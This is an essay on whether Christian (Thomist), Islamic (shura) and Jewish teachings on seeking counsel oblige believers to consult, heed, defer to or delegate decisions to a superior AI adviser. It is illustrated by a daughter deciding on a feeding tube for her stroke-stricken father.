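# Whether religious duties to seek counsel require deferring to a wiser AI

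## The argument from seeking counsel

Jewish, Christian and Muslim teachers have long held that a wise person asks for advice before making a serious decision. They had in mind human advisers, such as elders, scholars, friends and family. If an artificial intelligence (AI) system gives better advice than anyone a believer could ask, does the duty to seek counsel cover the system too? If so, the duty might require only asking and listening, or it might require doing what the system advises, or even letting the system decide. The ethics of Thomas Aquinas, the Islamic teaching on consultation (*shura*) and the Jewish teaching on counsel (*etzah*) all bear on these questions at some length.

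Some believers already ask AI for moral advice. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 695 Americans in two studies and found that the more religious ones were more open to moral advice from chatbots. This seemed to be mainly because religious people seek more moral advice in general. A smaller part of the effect came from seeing AI as a moral authority. Each study had only four Jewish and four Muslim participants, so the findings are weak evidence about anyone but American Christians. Their churches have not encouraged the practice, and Pope Leo XIV has warned against relying on AI as an oracle.

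### A daughter's decision

Suppose a woman's father has had a severe stroke. He can't speak, follow a conversation or swallow safely, and he left no written instructions. The doctors can put in a feeding tube, which may keep him alive for years in much the same state, or keep him comfortable without one while he dies. The doctors can't decide which is better on medical grounds alone, so they ask the daughter.

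In many countries she has to choose what her father would have chosen if he could decide, rather than what she prefers or thinks best. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* describes this as the usual rule, known as substituted judgment. Relatives are not very good at this, though estimates of their accuracy differ. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* puts them at no better than chance. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, cite an AI prototype that predicted patients' wishes with up to 70.6% accuracy, which its developers called on par with or better than typical estimates for relatives. That description would be an understatement if relatives were right only 50% of the time on yes-or-no choices, as chance would predict. Earp and colleagues want to go further and train a language model on the individual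 patient's own data, but they have not finished a prototype.

Suppose the hospital has such a system and its record is good, which goes somewhat beyond what exists now. Suppose also that researchers tested it in roughly the way Earp and colleagues recommend. They described medical situations to people who could still answer for themselves, asked what treatment they would want, and compared the answers with predictions from the system, relatives, doctors and clergy. The system's predictions were the most accurate. The daughter believes her father would have wanted the tube, because he was stubborn and hated giving up, but the system predicts that he would have refused it.

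### From consulting to delegating

She can *consult* the system, which means asking for its advice before deciding, without committing to follow it. A daughter who reads the prediction, disregards it and orders the tube has still consulted the system.

If she *heeds* the prediction, she gives it serious weight and needs a reason to depart from it. For example, after visiting a neighbour with a feeding tube, her father might have told her that he could put up with one, in a conversation the system has no record of. She would not be heeding the prediction if she ordered the tube just because that was her first thought.

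To *defer* is to adopt the adviser's conclusion in place of one's own, even without seeing the reasons for it. If the daughter defers, she gives no weight to the conversation in the car, treats it as settled that her father would have refused, and tells the doctors so.

To *delegate* is to hand over the decision itself, so that the adviser's answer takes effect without a further choice. On the first day she signs a form telling the hospital to act on whatever the system predicts, even if she is at home asleep when the answer arrives.

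Deferring and delegating can lead to the same treatment, but a daughter who defers still has to speak to the doctors, and she could balk at that point. Heeding and deferring are harder to tell apart from outside. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) draws the distinction more exactly. On the view Lange calls AI preemptionism, the output of a reliable system *replaces* a person's own reasons for or against a belief. Lange defends the rival view, that the output is one more reason to add to them, though possibly a very heavy one. A heavy enough reason nearly always outweighs the others, so someone who heeds and someone who defers could behave alike for years. They would act differently when the daughter remembers the car ride, because only someone who heeds would weigh that memory along with the advice.

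### The seven steps

A *superior adviser* is an AI system with a known record, in one field, of being right more often than the person asking. In the argument from seeking counsel, a duty to seek advice might lead to a duty to obey such an adviser, and then to permission to let it decide.

1. The wise have a duty to seek and weigh the counsel of those who see better.
2. What earns an adviser that attention is better insight.
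3. Some AI has, or will have, better insight.
4. So one has a duty to consult it and weigh its advice.
5. Weighing the advice of a known superior means following it when one disagrees.
6. So one has a duty to defer.
7. Someone who would always defer may as well delegate.

Steps 4 and 6 are conclusions, so anyone who rejects them has to find the fault in a premise. Step 4 supports only heeding the system, and the rest of the argument depends mostly on step 5. That step is somewhat plausible, because if the daughter follows the system only when it confirms what she already thought, it is hard to say what weight she gave it. Step 7 is similarly plausible, because if she is going to repeat the prediction to the doctors whatever it is, her part looks like a formality. Still, "may as well" is weaker than "must", so even if every step holds, the argument permits delegation without requiring it.

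### Three bodies of teaching

Much of the ethics of Thomas Aquinas (about 1225–1274), an Italian friar and theologian, comes from Aristotle and concerns virtues. A virtue is a settled habit of acting well, so an honest person tells the truth without having to work up to it each time. Prudence is the virtue of reasoning well about what to do. It guides every kind of good action, including brave ones, so Freddoso, in *St. Thomas on Prudence and the Moral Virtues*, warns against taking the word to mean caution, as it suggests in English. The duty to take advice comes from docility, the readiness to learn from others. Aquinas, in *Summa Theologiae*, makes docility a part of prudence because "no man is altogether self-sufficient in matters of prudence".

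Aquinas divides prudence into three acts in *Whether command is the chief act of prudence*, an article of the *Summa*. Counsel is inquiry, in which the daughter finds out what the tube would do, what life with it is like, and what her father used to say. Judgment is deciding what to conclude from those findings. Command is the order she gives herself to act on that judgment now. It is easy to overlook because it seems to add nothing to the judgment, yet people often reach a good decision and then fail to carry it out, which Freddoso traces to inconstancy or negligence. Aquinas notes in *Of The Virtues Which Are Connected With Prudence* that good counsel, good judgment and good command have different causes and sometimes occur separately. He ranks command highest because it is closest to the purpose of practical reasoning, which is action. He supports this by contrasting prudence with craft.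 A potter who spoils a pot on purpose is a better potter than one who spoils it by accident, but a person who does wrong on purpose is less prudent than one who does so by accident, because the deliberate wrongdoer fails at command.

Muslims believe the Qur'an is the word of God, revealed to the Prophet Muhammad in the seventh century. The hadith are reports of what the Prophet said and did, which scholars grade by how trustworthy they find the transmission, with grades such as "authentic" and "good". Jurists work out legal rulings from these sources, and use analogy and other methods for questions the sources don't cover. Al-Raysuni gives an example from family life in *The Place of Consultation in Islamic Life*. A verse of the Qur'an allows parents to wean a child before the age of two "by mutual consent and counsel". The commentator Ibn Kathir explained that this is blameless when the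 parents have consulted and agreed, and al-Raysuni concludes that neither parent may decide alone. Jurists have argued much more about the verses that commend consultation in general, 42:38 and 3:159.

Jewish teaching also comes in layers. The oldest is the Hebrew Bible, whose first five books are the Torah in the narrow sense. The Talmud, which rabbis completed in Babylonia around the sixth century, records generations of debate on subjects including law and scripture. Later scholars condensed the legal parts into codes, notably those by Maimonides in the twelfth century and Joseph Karo in the sixteenth. The law found throughout these layers is called halakhah. Din Online's *The Halachic Obligation of Consulting* (2014) traces one rule through them. The Talmud harshly warns any judge who decides a case by analogy without consulting a greater authority available to him. Maimonides made the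 warning a rule and called such a judge wicked and haughty, and Karo's code, the *Shulchan Aruch*, repeats the rule.

### Who disputes which step

The duty in step 1 is narrower in some of these texts than the argument needs. Al-Raysuni holds that consultation is mandatory for rulers and in matters that several people share, but only recommended in a person's private affairs. *Shūrā (Consultation) and Democracy*, a resolution by the jurists of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, puts the obligation on Muslims generally. On the Jewish side, Din Online finds a legal duty for judges and rabbis and a moral one for ordinary people facing weighty decisions. *Independent Decision-Making*, a talk from Yeshivat Har Etzion, an Israeli religious academy, objects to taking every worldly question to a rabbi. It quotes Shneur Zalman of Liadi, an early Hasidic leader, who wrote that Jews of old took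 such questions only to prophets, as when Saul asked Samuel about his father's lost donkeys. Cohen, in *Daat Torah*, also rejects the donkey story as proof of a duty to ask sages. The Har Etzion talk complains that rabbis lack training in medicine and finance, an objection that would not apply to a competent AI. It also complains that constant asking weakens a person's character, and a better adviser could make this worse.

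According to step 2, insight is the only reason to listen to an adviser. Al-Raysuni gives a different reason for consulting others in shared matters, which is that they have a stake in them. By that reasoning, the daughter should ask her brothers even if they are very bad at guessing their father's wishes. Al-Raysuni also cites Abraham, who asked his son's view of a divine command that was already final. These examples show that people consult for more than one purpose, but not that insight is a bad reason to seek out an adviser.

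The evidence for step 3, the claim that AI has better insight, is strongest in narrow fields. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports a system more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. But the daughter's problem is not one of diagnosis, and Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, doubts that a personalised predictor could help her at all, because she can read any messages her father left about feeding tubes herself, and if he left none, the model can at best infer his wishes from what people like him tend to want.

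Philosophers have disagreed most about step 5, the claim that weighing a superior's advice means following it against one's own view. Linda Zagzebski defends something close to it for human authorities, using what Lange calls the track-record argument, which holds that if someone reliably does better than you, adding your own reasons to theirs can only make you less accurate. Jennifer Lackey, Christoph Jäger and Lange himself reject replacing one's own reasons, partly because even a superior may have missed something the other person knows. Much older writers disagreed about a similar question. According to *Da'as Torah*, Chaim of Volozhin, a Lithuanian rabbi who died in 1821, endorsed the saying that one should seek advice and then do what one thinks best. Muslim jurists still disagree over whether a ruler must follow the counsel he receives, according to Islam.wiki's *Shura*. *How AI Models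 Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who stayed engaged with the reasoning. How far that counts against step 5 depends on how good the recommendations were, since the step concerns only advisers with a known better record.

Few religious communities live by anything like the general duty to defer in step 6, even toward their own scholars. Blau (2015), in *Daas Torah Revisited*, observes that no part of the Orthodox Jewish world lets its rabbis determine every personal and communal decision. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, raise a different objection. They argue that people become morally better by being inspired to act well, not by merely being told what to do, so designers should build AI moral advisers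 to inspire.

A Thomist can object to step 7 by pointing to command. The daughter who repeats the system's conclusion to the doctors still performs that act, but the one who signed the form on the first day has no command left to give when the answer comes. Lange raises a more practical concern, that someone must still be able to notice when the system has strayed outside its field or missed a fact. As Din Online explains the Jewish rule about judges, a judge who has consulted the wiser scholar must still make the final decision himself, and he alone is responsible for it.

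## Docility as a part of prudence in Aquinas

Aquinas's word *docilitas* comes from the Latin verb "to teach", and *Particular Practicables* (2025) uses the translation "teachableness". He did not mean "docile" in the modern English sense of tame and easily led. For a Thomist, the duty in step 1 of the argument from seeking counsel depends largely on one short article of the *Summa* about this quality and on what Aquinas wrote elsewhere about people who lack it.

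Docility is one of eight things prudence needs to work properly, along with memory, understanding, shrewdness, reasoning, foresight, circumspection and caution. *Aquinas's 'Integral Parts of Prudence' as a Resource for Human Formation* (Love, 2019) explains how Aquinas sorted them by function. People learn from others through docility and work things out alone through shrewdness. Memory and understanding hold that knowledge, and reasoning uses it. To act on it, people need foresight to direct the action to its goal, circumspection to check whether the circumstances spoil it, and caution to look out for harm that comes mixed with the good. In *The Summa Theologica* (English edition of 1947), Aquinas ranks foresight highest because the other seven exist to direct a particular action to its goal. Docility therefore has a fairly modest place, since it provides material for a decision but the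 person must still reason about what to do.

### Why everyone needs teaching

Aquinas argues in the *Summa* that docility is part of prudence because prudence is about particular actions. The daughter, for example, has to decide whether her father should have a feeding tube, not whether feeding tubes are good in general. Particular situations vary almost without limit, so no one can consider them all, and learning about them takes a long time. People therefore need others to teach them, especially old people with a sound understanding of which ends are worth pursuing. Aquinas also cites a line from Aristotle and two from the Bible, including Proverbs 3:5, which warns against leaning on one's own prudence.

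This argument has a gap, because even an eighty-year-old teacher can't have surveyed all the cases. Aquinas answers this in an earlier question, *Of Prudence, Considered In Itself*, where he says that experience reduces the infinity of particulars to a finite number that occur as a general rule, and that knowing these is enough for human prudence. In the article on memory, he explains that experience consists of many memories and that people need it to find out what is true in most cases. A nurse who has sat with hundreds of stroke patients knows how things usually go, even though she hasn't seen every possible patient. The daughter would need years on the ward to learn this first-hand, and the doctors want an answer soon.

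The first of the three objections is that every intellectual virtue requires docility, so it makes no sense to assign it to prudence in particular. Aquinas replies that docility is useful for all of them but belongs chiefly to prudence, for the reason he has just given. He is presumably contrasting prudence with subjects like geometry, where a student also needs a teacher but can check the proof and then no longer has to rely on the teacher's word.

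Another objection is that people deserve praise only for what is in their power, and some are born easier to teach. Aquinas grants that people have a natural aptitude for docility, but holds that effort does much to perfect it. He describes this effort as applying one's mind "carefully, frequently and reverently" to what one's elders teach, without neglecting it out of laziness or despising it out of pride.

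The last objection, which is partly a play on words, is that docility belongs to pupils, whereas prudence involves giving precepts and so belongs to "preceptors", or teachers. Aquinas answers that a person uses prudence to give precepts to himself as well as to others, so pupils need it too. He adds that even the learned must be docile in some respects, because nobody is self-sufficient in these matters. "The learned" is the 1947 translators' rendering of *maiores*, which means elders or betters and doesn't refer to learning. Aquinas is saying that people whom others look up to also need teaching.

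### Assertions without proof

Aristotle's line, from the sixth book of his *Ethics*, is that people should pay attention to the "undemonstrated assertions and opinions" of those who are experienced, older and prudent, no less than to their demonstrations, because experience lets them see principles. On a quick reading, this nearly establishes step 5, the claim that weighing a known superior's advice means following it when one disagrees. If an experienced person's word counts for as much as a proof, it is hard to see what grounds the listener has for disagreeing.

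In the article on understanding, Aquinas says that all reasoning starts from principles, which the reasoner takes as self-evident. Practical reasoning has two kinds. One is universal, such as that one should do evil to no one, and he thinks that people know such principles naturally. The other is particular, a right estimate of the end in the case at hand. The daughter may start from the universal principle that children should care for a dying parent. She also needs to see that for this man, at this stage, care means comfort (if that is so), and the nurse may have seen it as soon as she walked into the room. Aquinas says that this kind of seeing is also called "sense", because its object is a particular thing, but he means an inner sense that judges particulars, not eyesight.

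The nurse has no proof because a proof would have to start from what she sees. *Particular Practicables* translates the Latin *indemonstrabilibus* as "indemonstrable", which is more exact than "undemonstrated". A doctor who says "take these, I haven't time to explain" makes an undemonstrated assertion, but an explanation exists and the patient could ask for it later. Aristotle's reason for listening to experienced people, that experience lets them see principles, fits the nurse much better than the doctor. It doesn't obviously cover an adviser whose reasons exist but are too long or obscure for anyone to follow.

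The line supports taking an opinion seriously without seeing the reasons for it, but only if the listener has reason to think that the speaker has experience and prudence. The grounds for trust then lie in the speaker rather than the claim. This is a strong form of heeding. Such people earn attention (*attendere*), and one can attend closely to an opinion and still reject it. The phrase "no less than to their demonstrations" raises the standard, but less than it might seem. Aquinas holds that prudence deals with what is true in most cases, so even a good practical argument falls short of a proof in geometry, and a listener may sometimes have reason to resist it.

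Aquinas goes further in an article on hasty action, where he describes docility as the quality by which a person *acquiescit sententiis maiorum*. The 1947 edition has "accepting the opinions of others", but the Latin is closer to "acquiesces in the judgments of his elders". Someone who acquiesces in a judgment has more or less adopted it, which sounds like deferring. Docility also comes last in his list of steps, after reasoning, as if a person should think the matter through and then settle for what the elders say. This is probably the best evidence in these texts for a duty to defer, but it is weak. Aquinas says that a person should take the steps in order, but he doesn't explain why docility comes last, and all the steps belong to taking counsel. Judgment and command come afterwards and have failings of their own.

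### Whether docility is a duty

The article on docility gives weak support for Step 1's claim that seeking counsel is a duty. The English translation has "must" in the sentence about a man applying his mind to the teachings of the learned, but the Latin has no "must" and only describes what the effort consists of. The language of obligation appears in the line from Aristotle and in the remark that even the elders ought to be docile. The sins that Aquinas opposes to prudence give better support, because if failing to learn from others is a sin, people have a duty to learn from them.

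Aquinas holds that imprudence can be a sin. Merely lacking prudence may involve no sin, but lacking the prudence that one could and should have is sinful, because the person neglected to acquire it. Imprudence can also mean acting directly against prudence, and his example is a man who despises counsel.

Aquinas places lack of docility under precipitation, the vice of rushing into action. The word is a metaphor from falling. Reason is at the top of a staircase and bodily action is at the bottom, and a person should come down in order, through memory of the past, understanding of the present, shrewdness about what may happen, reasoning that compares one thing with another, and docility. Someone driven by impulse or passion skips these steps. The daughter would do this if she ordered the tube as soon as the doctors asked because she could not bear to think about her father dying. Precipitation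 also has a prouder form, which Aquinas calls rashness and traces to a refusal to submit to another's ruling. The daughter would come closer to that if she heard the nurse out and then dismissed what the nurse said because she refused to be told about her own father by a nurse.

In the article on good deliberation, Aquinas requires that a person be neither too slow nor too quick in taking counsel. When there is no time for counsel, a person has to rely on shrewdness. For example, someone who clears a choking man's airway without first seeking advice is not being precipitate.

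Negligence is a different failing. In the article on whether it opposes prudence, Aquinas treats it as a defect of command, not of counsel, caused by the lack of a prompt will. The negligent daughter knows that she should ring the nurse and means to do it, but lets the week go by. This still counts as a failure to take counsel if we add his remark, from the question on deliberation, that prudence takes good counsel *by commanding it*, since asking for advice is itself an act that a person has to carry out.

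Catholic teaching distinguishes mortal sins, which destroy a person's love of God, from venial ones, which do not. According to Aquinas, negligence is mortal if the person omits something necessary for salvation, or if their will has grown so slack about divine things that they no longer love God, which happens mainly when the neglect comes from contempt. Otherwise it is venial. Acting precipitately is likewise mortal when it comes from contempt for God's teaching. By this measure, someone who takes a job without asking anybody has probably sinned venially, if at all. The duty to seek counsel is mainly a duty to be the sort of person who learns from others. Aquinas doesn't say how many people one must ask, or that every decision needs an adviser.

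In *Whether counsel is about all things*, Aquinas says we don't need counsel about matters that are evident without inquiry, or about those where both the means and the way of using them are fixed. Love gives the example of forming letters when writing. Medicine and navigation do call for counsel because it is uncertain which means will work, and the daughter's problem is clearly of this kind.

Aquinas sets another limit on counsel that seems to contradict his article on docility. In *Of Counsel, Which Precedes Choice*, he says that people take counsel about means and never about the end, because anyone inquiring has to take the end for granted. Yet he values old people as teachers for their grasp of ends. These views may be compatible because being taught includes more than asking for advice. A daughter who has decided to keep her father alive whatever it takes can take counsel about how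 to do it. If the nurse helps her see that his comfort is what matters now, the nurse has taught her something about the end, and she can begin a new inquiry from there. Aquinas also allows that the end of one inquiry may be a means in another. If keeping her father alive is a means to doing right by him, the daughter can take counsel about that too.

### Deliberation, credulity and obedience

Aquinas borrows the word *eubulia* from Aristotle for the virtue of deliberating well. It is distinct from docility, though both concern counsel, because *eubulia* is skill in one's own inquiry. A very teachable person can have little of it. She might ask ten relatives for their opinions and believe each in turn, without being able to compare them. Aquinas also holds that *eubulia* requires both a good goal and a good method. Working out a clever way to do something evil is not good deliberation, and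 neither is planning a theft to give the money to the poor.

Aquinas also says, in discussing *eubulia*, that good people deliberate well about living virtuously but may deliberate poorly in particular fields, such as trade or war. A good person therefore has reason to consult specialists. He adds that some people are good at inquiry but poor at judgment. He thinks a ready imagination lets their minds move quickly from one thing to another, but they do not see things as they are. An adviser like that could give the daughter an excellent list of considerations and then draw the wrong conclusion from it.

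In the article on docility, Aquinas does not warn against believing too much. The only faults he names there are laziness and pride, which make people listen too little. His safeguards against credulity include reasoning and caution, which he treats elsewhere as parts of prudence alongside docility. He says caution is necessary because evil can look like good. In *Of Prudence, Considered In Itself*, he considers the objection that many people who have God's grace lack prudence because they depend on the advice of others. He replies that such people can at least tell that they need advice and can distinguish good counsel from bad. The same question includes Augustine's remark that prudence keeps watch so that bad advice does not deceive us unawares.

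People who can tell good advice from bad still seem to need advice, because recognising a good answer usually takes less ability than producing one. A patient who could never have made the diagnosis may well notice that the doctor has confused her with someone else. This argument gets weaker as the gap between adviser and listener widens, though, and Aquinas was writing about gaps between human beings.

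Aquinas also considers the suggestion that a person could do without prudence by following the advice of prudent people. In *The Distinctions Among the Intellectual Virtues*, he replies that someone who does a good thing only on another's advice is not yet acting perfectly, since his own reason isn't directing the action. Most people begin this way, and Aquinas doesn't call them wicked or foolish. But his reply fits badly with treating permanent reliance on an adviser as the height of docility. In the article on shrewdness, he says that docility disposes a person to *acquire* a right opinion from someone else, and a person who has acquired an opinion holds it as her own.

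Obedience is harder to separate from docility, because Aquinas says that docility belongs to the prudence of those who are under authority. But a person can obey a superior's order while thinking it mistaken, whereas docility changes what the person thinks and needs no order. The old people in the article hold no office, and nothing in it entitles them to punish anyone who ignores them. The clearest evidence that they differ is the remark that the elders themselves must be docile. This would make no sense if docility were obedience, because a person at the top of a hierarchy has no one there to obey, though he still has things to learn, possibly from people below him.

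### The gift of counsel

Aquinas does describe God as an adviser with complete knowledge. Counsel is one of the seven gifts of the Holy Spirit that Christian tradition draws from Isaiah. Aquinas calls these gifts dispositions that make the soul easy for the Spirit to move. He explains why people need the gift of counsel in almost the same terms as he explains docility. Human reason can't grasp all the particular and contingent things that may happen, so people need direction from God, who comprehends everything. Aquinas compares this with human affairs, where people who can't find an answer themselves ask those who are wiser.

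Aquinas says that in receiving the gifts the human mind is moved and is not the mover, and that judging and commanding belong to the mover. He gives God this role because God comprehends *all* things. That reason does not extend to a very capable AI, because a system that has seen ten million cases has still seen only a finite number, as the nurse has. Even God, on this account, moves rational creatures through their own inquiry and leaves their free will intact. Aquinas adds that a mind under the Spirit's direction becomes able to direct itself and others, so it would be odd to cite divine counsel in favour of an adviser that leaves people less capable of governing themselves.

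### An adviser with countless cases

Aquinas had only human teachers in mind when he wrote about docility, so extending the duty to AI depends on whether his reasons carry over. The reason from limited experience carries over well. He says that people need teaching "especially" from the old, not only from them, and the old have had time to see many cases. On his account, we need experience to find out what is true for the most part. The hospital system that predicts patients' wishes finds this out from far more patients than any nurse will meet. If the daughter should listen to the nurse because cases vary and time is short, she has the same reasons to listen to the system. The text therefore gives some support to step 4, the duty to consult such a system and weigh its advice.

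A strict Thomist could reply that the system has no experience, because experience is made of memories and Aquinas places memory in the sensory part of the soul, which a computer program doesn't have. This seems a weak objection to consulting the system. The daughter doesn't get the nurse's memories either, only what the nurse tells her. If the system is right more often about what usually happens, she has the benefit that experience was supposed to provide. The objection has more force against extending Aristotle's line about undemonstrated assertions to the system. Aristotle there credits experienced people with *seeing* something in the particular case, and Aquinas attributes this to an inner sense trained by memory and experience.

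Knowing what is true in most cases is also not enough to decide a particular one. In his article on circumspection, Aquinas gives the example of showing affection, which is generally a good way to win someone's love but fails if the other person is proud or suspects flattery. The system may be right that most men like the father would refuse the tube. But only the daughter knows what he said about his neighbour's tube, and a circumstance of that kind can make a general rule fail.

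The requirement of a sound grasp of ends is harder for an AI to meet. In *Of Prudence, Considered In Itself*, Aquinas says that people form a right estimate of ends through the habits of moral virtue. An adviser without these habits could not be the kind of teacher he most recommends. These texts can't settle whether an AI could have them, or something that serves the same function. But Aquinas also recognises an imperfect prudence, which finds good means to some limited end, as a prudent sailor or businessman does, and he says that wicked people can have it. Passengers can reasonably take a sailor's advice about the weather without inquiring into his character. An AI could be an adviser of this sort wherever someone else has set the end. In the daughter's case, the rule of substituted judgment has set it, since she has to find out what her father would have chosen. If she asks the system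 whether it is good for a man to live on in that condition, she is asking about an end, and its record at predicting patients' wishes is little evidence of how well it will answer.

Perhaps an AI trained on human writing is better understood as a way of reaching human teachers. Aquinas learned much of his ethics from Aristotle, who had been dead for more than 1,500 years, so he plainly didn't think a teacher had to be present. But a book contains what its author thought, while an AI can produce an answer that no experienced person ever held. The daughter then can't rely on the experience of the people who wrote the training text, and has to judge the AI by its own record. A superior adviser has a good record by definition, which is a reason to trust it, but perhaps not a reason for the reverence that Aquinas also asks of a learner.

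Aquinas's point about the elders would apply to the system as well. If no one can consider every case, an adviser that has considered a great many will still meet new ones, and should be ready to learn from people who know less overall. In the hospital, the daughter could tell the system what her father said about the neighbour, and the prediction might change.

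## Shura and the dispute over whether counsel binds

Aquinas thought that even people others look up to should be ready to learn, sometimes from those below them. In a more striking example, God tells the Prophet Muhammad in the Qur'an to consult his followers. Muslim scholars have long argued about who else must consult and whether a leader who asks for counsel must follow it.

### The two verses

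The command to the Prophet is in verse 3:159. Al-Raysuni, in *Al-Shura*, dates it to just after the battle of Uhud in 625, which the Muslims of Medina lost to an army from Mecca. God tells the Prophet that his followers would have left him if he had been harsh with them. God then tells him to pardon them, pray for them and consult them, and to put his trust in God "when thou hast decided".

Verse 42:38 is older, from the years before the Muslims moved to Medina. It describes believers as people who pray regularly, settle their affairs by consultation among themselves and spend on others, but it contains no command. Al-Jassas, a tenth-century jurist, argued that God would not have mentioned consultation alongside faith and prayer unless believers had a duty to practise it. His argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the same passage praises people who forgive when they are angry,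 and forgiveness is not usually a legal duty.

The verses also seem to describe different situations. Crone (2001), in *Shūrā as an Elective Institution*, takes 3:159 to be about a person in authority consulting his subordinates, and 42:38 to be "perhaps" about equals who share power. She adds that neither the wording of 42:38 nor its commentators make its meaning clear. Keeping the two situations apart makes the later disagreements easier to follow.

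### Who has to consult

Ibn Atiyya, a judge and Qur'an commentator in twelfth-century Spain, made the strongest claim about rulers. He called consultation one of the foundations of Islamic law and held that a ruler who fails to consult people of knowledge and piety must lose his office. He said this was beyond dispute.

Ibn Arafa, a later Tunisian jurist, disputed this view and said that nobody else had ever held it. Scholars had ruled that even a *fasiq*, someone who falls short of the law's standard of righteousness, may stay in office as ruler. Ibn Arafa thought that failing to consult was a lesser fault, so a ruler couldn't lose his position for it.

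Ibn Ashur, a twentieth-century Tunisian scholar, replied that the two faults differ in whom they hurt. A *fasiq* harms only himself, while a ruler who consults nobody endangers the interests of the whole community. This distinction fits a ruler who drinks in private, but it applies poorly to one who takes bribes, because bribery harms others too. Still, Ibn Ashur is probably right that the duty to consult weighs more heavily on people whose mistakes affect others.

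Even Ibn Atiyya would remove a ruler only for failing to seek counsel, and his statement leaves open whether the ruler must follow it. It is also unclear who could have removed such a ruler. Rahman, in *The Principle of Shura and the Role of the Umma in Islam*, notes that classical Sunni theorists allowed the community to depose a caliph, yet insisted that Islam prohibits rebellion even against a tyrant. Rahman also notes that shura never became an institution that could restrain a tyrant. Bakour (2025), in *Reconceptualizing Political Obedience in Islamic Thought*, argues that Muslims owe their rulers only conditional obedience and expect them to consult scholars.

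Al-Raysuni considers consultation mandatory for rulers, in shared matters, and for judges in difficult cases. In private affairs, he leaves people to decide whether to consult, whom to ask and how necessary it is, depending on the matter's complexity and stakes. He considers asking always praiseworthy but warns that a general obligation could become an intolerable burden.

This makes it hard to show that step 4 of the argument from seeking counsel, the duty to consult a superior AI and weigh its advice, applies to private decisions. On al-Raysuni's account, a woman choosing between two jobs does nothing wrong if she asks her sister and ignores a system that gives better career advice. The daughter in the hospital does have to consult her brothers because they have a stake in the decision, but that reason does not apply to the system.

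Where the Qur'an or the Prophet has given a definite ruling, Muslims may consult about how and when to apply it, but no one may consult about whether to accept it.

### When the wiser person asks

Abu Hurayra, one of the Prophet's Companions (the followers who knew him personally), said that he had never seen anyone consult his companions more than the Prophet did. Al-Raysuni argues that the Prophet needed advice less than anyone, because he received revelation from God, so if even he had to consult, other leaders certainly have to. He adds that even if consulting was only desirable for the Prophet, as some scholars think, it would still be mandatory for everyone else.

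The argument from seeking counsel concerns people who consult advisers wiser than themselves, but here the Messenger consults people less wise than he is. Al Islam's *The Holy Quran with Five Volume Commentary (Vol 2)*, an Ahmadiyya work, cites a report that God and His Messenger needed nobody's advice, but that God made consultation a mercy for people. If that report is right, step 2 doesn't cover this case, just as it doesn't cover Abraham's question to his son.

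But this creates a difficulty for al-Raysuni. If the Prophet consulted people only to teach them or to set an example, "all the more" would not follow, because a less gifted leader has no greater need than he had to set an example. It follows only if the Prophet also wanted good answers, which other leaders are more likely to lack.

There is some evidence that the Prophet Muhammad accepted correction from his companions. On the march to Tabuk his men were starving, and he gave them permission to slaughter the camels that carried their water. Umar, who later became the second caliph, objected that they would be short of animals to ride. He suggested that they pool their remaining food and that the Prophet pray over it, and the Prophet agreed. No Muslim would consider Umar wiser than the Prophet, but he had thought of something that mattered. If a prophet can miss something that a less wise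 adviser notices, the designers of a superior AI should expect their system to do so too, and should let the people it advises correct it.

### Binding and instructive counsel

Counsel is *binding* if the leader has to act on what his advisers, or most of them, agree on. It is *instructive* if he only has to listen to it and learn from it before deciding for himself. In the terms used so far, a leader who properly takes instructive counsel heeds it. According to al-Raysuni, most early scholars thought counsel was instructive, while a growing number of modern ones think it is binding.

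The most obvious evidence for the older view is the end of 3:159. The Prophet consults "them", but the verb in "when thou hast decided" is singular, so he seems to decide alone. Al-Bukhari, the ninth-century compiler of one of the most respected hadith collections, makes a similar point in a chapter heading. As translated in Hadith Unlocked's *96.30 “…And who (conduct) their affair by mutual consultation…”*, consultation comes before the decision, and once the Prophet had decided, nobody could go ahead of God and His Messenger.

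But the verse shows only who decides, and a leader can decide to do what his advisers want, as the Prophet had recently done. Before Uhud he wanted to stay in Medina and fight the Meccans from inside the city. Many of the Companions feared this would look like cowardice and urged him to march out, until he gave way and put on his armour. Some then regretted pushing him and told him to stay if he wished. He answered that a prophet who has put on his armour must not take it off until he has gone out to battle.

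Modern supporters of binding counsel point out that the Prophet gave up his own plan for the majority's. Their opponents answer that the Muslims lost, and that God meant the defeat to warn later generations not to overrule their leader. Al-Raysuni's argument against this reading is stronger. He says the Muslims were winning until some archers disobeyed orders and left their position on the mountainside to collect spoils. The Qur'an's detailed account of the defeat doesn't blame the decision to leave the city. It would also be odd for God to command the Prophet to consult his followers straight after a battle meant to show the danger of listening to them.

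Al-Bukhari's heading uses the second half of the story, in which the Prophet refuses to turn back. This shows that consultation has to end at some point, but it is weak evidence that a leader may overrule a majority. As the story is told, the Companions hadn't changed their minds about tactics. They offered to defer to him, and he declined.

The truce of Hudaybiyya, three years after Uhud, is better evidence for instructive counsel. The Prophet had set out on pilgrimage to Mecca and agreed to terms with the Meccans, though most of his Companions found them humiliating. Al-Raysuni answers that the Prophet was following a revelation, so there was nothing to consult about. His best evidence is the Prophet's reply to Umar's protest, that he was God's Messenger and would never disobey Him. Al-Raysuni also cites a verse in which God says that He held the two sides back from fighting, but the verse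 is clearer evidence that God approved of the outcome than that He had ordered the terms in advance. If al-Raysuni is right, the truce is not a precedent for leaders who receive no revelations.

After the truce, the Prophet told the Companions three times to slaughter the animals they had brought for sacrifice and shave their heads, and nobody moved. His wife Umm Salama advised him to go out and do both himself without speaking to anyone. He did, and the Companions followed his example. He took her advice because it was good, and no majority had backed it, so the story fits neither side's position very well.

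The captives from Badr, a battle the year before Uhud, are a difficult case for anyone who trusts majorities. Abu Bakr, later the first caliph, wanted to ransom the prisoners, and Umar to kill them. The Prophet chose ransom, which al-Raysuni infers was what most Companions wanted. God then rebuked them. Al-Raysuni says the rebuke was for the greed of those who wanted the money, not for the policy. Even on that reading, the story is better evidence that the Prophet followed majorities than that majorities are right.

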